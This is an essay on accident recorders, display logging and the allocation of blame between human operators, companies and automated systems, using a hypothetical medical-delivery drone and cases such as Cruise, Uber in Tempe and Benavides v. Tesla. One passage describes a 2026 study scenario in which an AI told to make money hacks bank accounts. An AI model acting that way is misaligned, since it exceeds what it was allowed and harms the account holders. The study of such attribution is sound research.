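Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including sensor readings, the pilots' control movements and the autopilot's settings, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). A second recorder stores cockpit sound. Both have limited memory and overwrite their oldest data. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the event.

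The standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, also include the format of the pilots' electronic displays, such as which map view was on, among the data to be recorded if the aircraft can supply it. This is a useful precedent for adaptive screens, but a format code doesn't capture the image the pilots saw. The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended cockpit image recorders since 2000. Pilots' unions have opposed them, largely because they fear misuse of the footage.

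A car's event data recorder covers a much shorter time. US rules have required these recorders to store speed, braking and similar data for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the regulator extended this to 20 seconds for future models, which would still miss the first 10 seconds of a 30-second decision.

UN Regulation No. 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, requires a separate data storage system that records when the automation switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Where relevant, it also records the reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. Investigators can usually use this log to tell whether the car or the driver was driving at a given second, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to take over, because it contains the request but no image of the road or the dashboard.

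### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version that also stores the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. Such an explanation is realistic for the drone's planner, whose reasoning consists of a few weights and sums, but much less realistic for a neural network.

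The fields in the 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues include the readings of each sensor, the commands to each motor, text from the user, text replies from the robot, and a code for each decision, with space for a reason. All fields are optional except housekeeping ones such as the time. The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and camera images every ten, which would give an investigator 15 readings and three pictures from the drone operator's half-minute.

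The researchers tested the idea by staging accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out a day in a warehouse. A worker wearing a powered suit for lifting boxes scuffled with a colleague, who fell. The worker then carried on alone, against his manager's advice, and was hurt when the suit lost power and a box fell on him. Two investigators who did not know the scenario inspected the scene, interviewed everybody and read the suit's log, which recorded 12 values every second.

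In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero when the worker fell, so the investigators concluded that the power had failed. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but the muscle sensor data were missing because of a fault that day.

Although Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, it emerged in the debriefing that a broken recorder could also produce them. They recommend a "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The drone's record needs a similar entry for the screen. Without one, an empty "explanation shown" field could mean that the operator saw no explanation or that the logger failed.

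The investigators also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and wanted a tool that could plot them or play them back. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

RoboTIPS, the project behind these trials, reports that investigators also worked out what had happened in a staged accident with a care robot and in an invented case where a virus changed a toy dog's behaviour. These results are encouraging but don't measure how much the recorder helped. No second team investigated the same accident without the log, and the organisers had chosen the causes. A trial with an adaptive screen would be a harder test, because the investigators would also have to find out what the screen had displayed.

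### Recording what was on the screen

An adaptive display can show different things for the same sensor data, so the console has to log the display too. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) includes what a care robot's touch screen displays in its list of data to store. But the 2022 draft standard for robot recorders has no dedicated field for screen layout, only one for text replies and some spare fields that makers can define. IEEE 7001 grades transparency separately for accident investigators, but display fields still need to be specified.

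A decision record for the drone might contain these invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Alarm 14:32:07; layout change 14:32:17; operator's answer 14:32:31 |
| Sensor state | Rotor 3 producing 22% less thrust than normal for its power; light wind; camera image of the street |
| Options | Land in the field, or fly on; no other landing site evaluated |
| Recommendation | Fly on. Harm score 1.2, against 1.5 for landing, including 0.5 for late delivery |
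| Explanation shown | "Fly on. Landing delays the patient by 40 minutes; the risk of a fall on a busy street is 1 in 500." |
| Display configuration | Emergency layout; map reduced from 14:32:17, street no longer visible |
| Reason for the configuration | Thrust reserve fell below 15%, so the rotor gauge took the space |
| Operator action | Did not open "why?"; pressed "Fly on" |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, display rules 1.7, map data of 1 October |

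Without the two display rows, this record would be damning for the operator, because it would show that they approved the flight despite a camera image of a crowded street. With those rows, an investigator can see that the street was on the operator's map for ten seconds and disappeared 14 seconds before the operator answered. Engineers also need the reason for the change, because a badly chosen threshold and a wrong workload estimate need different repairs.

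The console can record what was on screen in two ways. It can log each layout change and the data displayed, so that investigators can recreate the screen by running the old software again. These files are small, but the company has to keep every past version of the software and maps in working order. The console can also record video of the screen. At 2 megabits a second, an eight-hour shift takes about 7 gigabytes, and six months of round-the-clock video from one console takes about 4 terabytes. That is a lot for a recorder inside a drone, but storing it in a control room on the ground is cheap. Investigators could also use the video to find errors in the layout log, so it is worth keeping both.

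Neither method can show that the operator noticed the street during those ten seconds. An eye tracker could show only where the operator looked. The company could run a better test by replaying the same 30 seconds in a simulator for 40 other operators, 20 with the map as it was and 20 with the street visible throughout. If many more of the second group landed, the layout probably contributed to the decision. This test follows the why-because analysis that Winfield and colleagues recommend, in which investigators decide whether one event helped to cause another by asking what would have happened without it.

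### The explanation given then and the one given later

After the crash, engineers might establish that the late-delivery penalty tipped the planner towards flying on. The company needs this explanation to fix the planner, but the operator never saw it. If the company's file contains only the later explanation, readers may assume that the operator knew about the penalty and accepted it.

The record should store the exact words shown on the screen, even if they were wrong, and add later explanations as separate entries with their own dates and authors. This matters most when a language model generates the text. The model may produce a different and better sentence from the same data if it is run again a month later, and no one could recover the original from the software version alone.

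The draft standard for robots comes close to mixing the record of a decision with later explanations of it. It proposes that a robot could use its stored data to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this would conflict with their rule that data only flow into the recorder. Using a copy of the data could solve that problem, but the answer would still be an explanation made after the event. The recorder should log it as new output, in a separate entry from the original decision.

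### What the law makes companies keep

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article lists minimum log contents, including who verified each result, but it lists none for power grids or traffic. A provider there could log every recommendation and omit the screen layout, although a regulator might object that nobody can monitor an adaptive system without a record of the layout.

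Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, to the extent that the logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with a major accident investigation. The Ethiopian report on flight 302, for example, appeared more than three years after the crash. A company should therefore suspend deletion of its logs as soon as an accident or near miss happens.

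Even this minimum may not apply to the drone company. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the laws for aircraft and other Section B products will take up requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Those articles include the logging capability in Article 12 but not the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26. The software may therefore have to be able to keep a log, but aviation law alone would determine how long the log must be kept.

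The Machinery Regulation is more specific about decisions. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work at varying levels of autonomy, Annex III, section 1.2.1 requires machines to be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. The same section separately requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must be available for five years after each upload. Both records exist "exclusively" to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies. Neither requirement gives an injured worker a right to see the data or covers what the worker's screen displayed.

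### Cruise had the video

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

The car's cameras had recorded the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024), which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. As planned, Cruise's staff played the video without telling the officials what it showed, but the internet connection kept faltering.

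Cruise also had to file a written report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Prosecutors said, according to ArcaMax, that the report left out the dragging and that employees later provided the video showing it. Three weeks after the collision, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, saying Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

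Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. Courthouse News reports in *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* that Cruise also had to cooperate with further inquiries and file annual reports, and that officials gave it credit for its internal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

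The problem arose because the regulator learned about the data through the company's own summary. A better recorder would not have prevented it, since the data survived and the right people had seen them.

### Who controls the record, and who may use it

Winfield and colleagues point out that after an accident with a care robot, a family would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill to learn what went wrong. Similarly, the drone company would hold the record of a crash that its own penalty for late delivery might have caused. The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues offers little protection against tampering. Its checksum, a short number computed from each entry, can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who altered an entry could compute a new one.

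If the console sends an entry's cryptographic fingerprint to an outside body within seconds, the company can't later change the entry without producing a mismatch. *AUDITA* (2026) takes a related approach, using ledger technology to trace the causes of harm after an incident. But a fingerprint helps only if someone hands over the file, and Cruise's problem was an omission rather than a forged video. For serious incidents, the company should have to send the complete record directly to the investigators before anyone writes a summary.

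Operators also have reason to object, because a log that can reconstruct an emergency can also reconstruct every slow response and every disagreement with the software during routine work. If managers use it for discipline, operators may avoid overrides and stop reporting near misses. Much of this risk comes from recording everything all the time, so the company could delete routine screen video after the minimum period and keep only the entries around alarms and overrides. The console's estimates of workload or attention are more sensitive than its record of which layout was shown, and investigators can usually identify the layout without physiological data such as the operator's pulse.

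Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for decades. Under international rules, the purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. EU law restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, although a court or other competent authority can release them if it decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to safety investigations. Airlines that routinely analyse flight data must do so without punishing crews, and many let only a trusted intermediary link a flight to a pilot's name. The principle of "just culture" protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes made in line with their training, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

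*AUDITA* separates learning from blame less strictly. It proposes using the same certified record for a blame-free safety analysis and for an account of who contributed how much, which would go to insurers, regulators and liability claims. A shared record would at least stop a company from giving two different accounts. But operators will make fewer candid comments if they know these will end up in the liability file. It would be better to share the machine's data and the screen record under fixed rules, and keep interviews with the safety investigators separate and protected.

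Complete secrecy would not serve operators either. In the invented record, the layout log is the best evidence that the street had disappeared from the map. The operator should therefore have a right to a copy, even if the company would prefer not to release it.

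## Who is responsible when the operator was shown a reason?

If the drone falls on the street, the screen record may count in the operator's favour. But it will also show that the display gave a reason for flying on, with the risk in plain figures, and that the operator pressed "Fly on". The company could argue that the operator knew the risk and accepted it. Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could have known and done in the time available.

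### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** They can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** They know enough about their situation, including which action would reduce the risk. They don't have to know everything.
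- **Self-control:** They can decide on any of the available actions and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** They want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

The first three together are enough for moral responsibility. An operator who flies on out of spite lacks the fourth, so they oversee the drone badly, but they are still responsible for the result. All four conditions come in degrees, and in the drone case they depend on time at least as much as on the explanation:

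| | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Good, if the landing command works and the field stays within reach | Doubtful, because the operator has to press the command almost at once |
| Epistemic access with the explanation | Fair: the operator knows the delay and the stated risk | Poor: there is time to read about half the sentence |
| Epistemic access without it | Poor: the operator has to work out the risk from the gauges and the map | Almost none |
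| Self-control | Good, unless the operator is exhausted | Weak: the operator can react but hardly deliberate |
| Fitting intentions | Depend on the operator and on what the company rewards | The same |

The drone's 22-word explanation takes five to six seconds to read at about four words a second. An operator with three seconds would read as far as the 40-minute delay and miss the 1 in 500 figure, but the record would still show that the whole sentence was on the screen.

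Sterz and colleagues do count some split-second reactions as self-controlled, such as hitting the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure a worker. But the right choice is obvious there and isn't for the drone, so an operator with three seconds would probably just follow the recommendation.

Even with 30 seconds, the operator may not have known about the company's late-delivery penalty, and may have trusted the planner to weigh only the patient's needs against the danger to people in the street. But they knew the delay and the risk, and could have decided that the risk was too high, so they bear some responsibility. They bear much less if the risk was 1 in 100 and the screen showed 1 in 500.

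An operator can also be at fault for not knowing something. If we apply the conditions only to the moment of the emergency, they excuse an operator who missed the alarm while watching a film. We should also apply them to the moment when the operator started the film, knowing that an alarm might come. An operator who dozes off at the end of a 14-hour shift is less to blame, and more of the blame falls on the manager who scheduled the shift.

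The company can also weaken the fourth condition by making operators afraid to override the system. Sterz and colleagues also allow that several people can be responsible for the same risk. The explanation shown to the operator didn't mention the late-delivery penalty, but even if it had, the manager who approved the penalty would be no less responsible.

### Gaps, crumple zones and control

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what they can predict and control. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it.

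This could apply to the neural network that estimates the drone's risk, if it kept learning in service and nobody could have foreseen its mistake. It doesn't apply to the late-delivery penalty, which somebody chose, or to the decision to give an operator 30 seconds. Even with the network, somebody decided to rely on it for flights over a town. The gap is therefore probably narrower than it first looks, because people make ordinary decisions about how to design and use most systems that surprise their makers.

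Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite problem, that responsibility lands on somebody who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

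Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may blame whoever was at the controls.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent both outcomes with their account of meaningful human control, an idea that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

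The drone's planner fails the tracking condition if it gives punctuality more weight than the safety of people in the street, because it is then responding to the wrong reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to an action but not to more distant ones. A drone that obeys "Fly on" at once does what its operator wants, but it may still ignore what the town's residents could reasonably ask of it.

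An operator who doesn't know about the penalty doesn't understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, even if the company names them as the responsible person. The engineer who set the weights is a better candidate, provided they knew how operators would use the planner.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* favours the term "control-gap" and treats building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk as the main task, rather than finding somebody to blame. That is the better priority before an accident, but afterwards somebody still has to pay for the injured person's treatment, and somebody may lose their job or go to court.

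### Can an explanation shift responsibility?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations software produces after a decision can move responsibility away from the system's designers.

1. People blame someone partly for the reasons on which they acted. Software that offers reasons looks like something that acts on reasons, so people may blame the software.
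2. An explanation seems to give its recipients understanding and control. If it does not, people may hold them responsible for an outcome they could not change. A bank's software might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they had too little collateral, which is no help to somebody who has no more.
3. Designers choose what the explanation includes. They can use it to draw attention to the software or the recipient and away from themselves.

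They mostly have in mind recipients who are subject to a decision, such as loan applicants. They discuss users only briefly, noting that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closer to the harmful decision. Extending the argument to operators is therefore an extra step, but a plausible one, because the drone operator has a button as well as an explanation and so looks even more in control than a loan applicant.

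The opposing argument is that explanations help people contest a decision and trace its faults. The philosopher Scott Robbins, whom Lima and colleagues cite, sees explanations mainly as a way to keep people in meaningful control. Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations that state what would have changed the outcome, so that people could challenge it. The planner's 1 in 400 threshold is an explanation of this kind. An operator who suspects the risk is higher can use the threshold to justify landing, and after a crash it can help an engineer find the company's penalty.

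Each argument seems right about a different kind of explanation. If an explanation includes the facts that matter and the operator has time to read it, it gives them more knowledge and so rightly increases their responsibility. An explanation that is too long, incomplete or unfaithful adds evidence against the operator without helping them decide. No explanation gives the operator more causal power, so the company can't make them responsible just by showing them a reason or by asking them to accept responsibility on a confirmation screen.

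Lima and colleagues don't want to abandon explanations. Like Rudin, they recommend models that people can read directly over explanations added afterwards. They also recommend testing with the people who will use the system or be subject to it, and they want binding regulation because they doubt that designers will volunteer to take the blame.

### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame usually describe an accident to members of the public and ask who was at fault. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presented participants with cases in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

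Human supervision seemed to reduce the blame placed on a machine. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, a machine that was driving got an average blame rating of 57 when a human supervised it and 68 when a second machine did, even though the mistakes were identical. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence doesn't explain the difference.

The drone case is similar if flying on is a mistake that the operator doesn't correct. But Awad and colleagues found no such difference in a third experiment, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The rotor case is also a dilemma, so their main result may not apply to it.

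*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people make allowances for a driver who has no time to react. The 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming.

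Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but this didn't reduce the blame. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the vehicle's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to look for a podcast. Operators could therefore be blamed for mind-wandering, which happens during dull supervision whether or not they want it to.

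People sometimes blame the machine more than the human. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driver, and blamed the machines more for the same mistakes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user. Neither case involved a person whose job was to catch the machine's mistakes, which may be why the machine was blamed more.

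Supervisors can be blamed even when they have little control. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey about surgical robots in which about 40% of responses blamed the surgeon even when the robot made most or all of the decisions, while 25% blamed the manufacturer and 21% blamed the hospital.

A court can't make software pay damages, so any blame that people put on it has to be reassigned to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told all the participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

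Three participants had given the same answer at first, but they redistributed the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

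Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Participant C raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the company's, although nothing about the case had changed. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim. In 27%, the user or the victim received more than proportional scaling would have given them.

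These users had prompted an AI and were not supervising a dangerous machine, so the percentages don't apply to drone operators. The result does suggest a drawback to interfaces that present software as an independent decision-maker, because a jury that at first blames "the planner" may end up blaming the operator.

### Does transparency change the blame?

Only a few experiments have varied whether the machine gives a reason for its decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, software rejected a woman's job application with no explanation, with the explanation that she lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was a woman.

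The ordinary explanation did not change how much participants blamed the software, its developer or its user. The sexist explanation increased blame on the developer and the user, but not on the software. The second study, about a hospital that used software to prioritise patients, had broadly similar results.

This is evidence that an explanation doesn't always move blame to the machine. It is weaker evidence about operators, because the "user" was a company or a hospital and the explanation came after the decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha also cite an early study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users. None of these experiments tests the argument the drone company would make, that the operator saw the reason beforehand and could have refused.

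Another experiment is closer to the operator's position, though it varied the available actions rather than the explanation. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. For some participants, software left only four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

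Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

But the experiment also gives a reason to distrust that sense of responsibility. Participants with several options felt more responsible, even though in the last emergency, just before the questionnaire, every option ended with the drone crashing. A company could exploit this by giving operators two choices that make little difference to the outcome.

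### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The operator got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

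A warning 0.2 seconds before the crash does not meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because it gives the operator neither useful knowledge nor causal power. But she was also supposed to watch the road. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and its failure to deal with operators' complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

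The criminal consequences were much more one-sided. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages while a television programme played on another phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

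Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits the operator's conduct. The operator had a real chance to prevent the death, so she was not an innocent person blamed for a machine's failure. But Uber had also made several of the decisions that led to the death, and only she faced criminal charges. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family, but companies can insure against such claims, and an operator has no similar protection against a criminal record.

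### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault between the driver and Tesla. In 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped, with his foot on the accelerator.

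Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, because the company told drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged people to trust the system too much, and that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

The jury set compensation at about $129 million. Under Florida law each party generally pays only its own share, which was about $43 million for Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

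The verdict shows that a maker can't necessarily escape liability by telling people to pay attention. Two people can both be fully responsible morally, but the percentages of fault a jury assigns have to add up to 100. If the drone company persuaded a Florida jury that the operator had read and accepted the risk, each point of fault that moved to the operator would reduce the company's share of the compensation. But employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence, which would remove much of that benefit. An outside software maker would have more to gain from blaming the operator.

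### Immunity until a valid request to take over

By contrast, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". That person generally can't be convicted of an offence arising from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving, but they remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

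The car can end this immunity with a "transition demand", a request that the user take control within a set period. The car must make the request in a way the user can perceive and allow enough time to prepare. It must keep driving itself during that period, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The user is immune until the period ends, then has a driver's normal legal responsibilities again.

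If a similar rule applied to drones, a request with three seconds' notice should not count. The rule also prevents a company from transferring responsibility to the user just by displaying a reason on the screen. The car must make a proper request and give the user time to act on it. But the period ends at a fixed point, so a driver who needs slightly longer may become responsible before understanding the traffic. The Act doesn't itself require the car to explain why it is handing over, although a reason could help the driver to recover faster.

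The Act became law in May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. In 2025 it said it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027, so drivers can't rely on the immunity yet. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which addresses one of the complaints against Tesla.

### Making the manufacturer pay

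The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation rather than criminal blame. People injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the directive explicitly counts software as a product. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a drone company that wrote its own planner could be liable for it.

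A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its design, its instructions and how people will foreseeably use it. A display could therefore count as a defect if it removes the street from the map during an emergency or gives operators a reason they have no time to read, even when every rotor and sensor works.

Two rules help claimants who can't see inside the software:

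- **Disclosure:** Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defects:** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

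A manufacturer that withheld the drone's screen log would therefore risk losing the argument about the defect. The second presumption could also help victims where the AI Act's oversight rules apply. If a high-risk system lacked the override that Article 14 requires, and somebody was hurt because a grid operator couldn't override it, the victim might not need to prove separately that the system was defective.

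Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake both caused the harm, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. An injured bystander could therefore claim the full amount from the manufacturer even if the operator's carelessness contributed. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from others under national law. A court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault.

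This removes much of the financial reason to blame the operator when responding to the victim, a reason the Florida rule leaves in place. It doesn't protect the operator from dismissal or prosecution. National law still governs negligence claims against the operator or the delivery company, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

The directive has been in force since December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that come onto the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two identical-looking consoles may fall under different laws for years to come. People injured on the ground by a drone may not need the directive. German aviation law, for example, already makes the keeper of an aircraft pay for injuries it causes in an accident, without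 proof of fault.

The hardest case for the directive is a drone that works exactly as its maker intended. Suppose the 1 in 500 figure was correct, the display was clear, the planner contained no hidden penalty, and the operator had time to think, but the drone falls anyway. The victim would have to persuade a court that people in a street are entitled to expect a drone not to take that risk on a patient's behalf.
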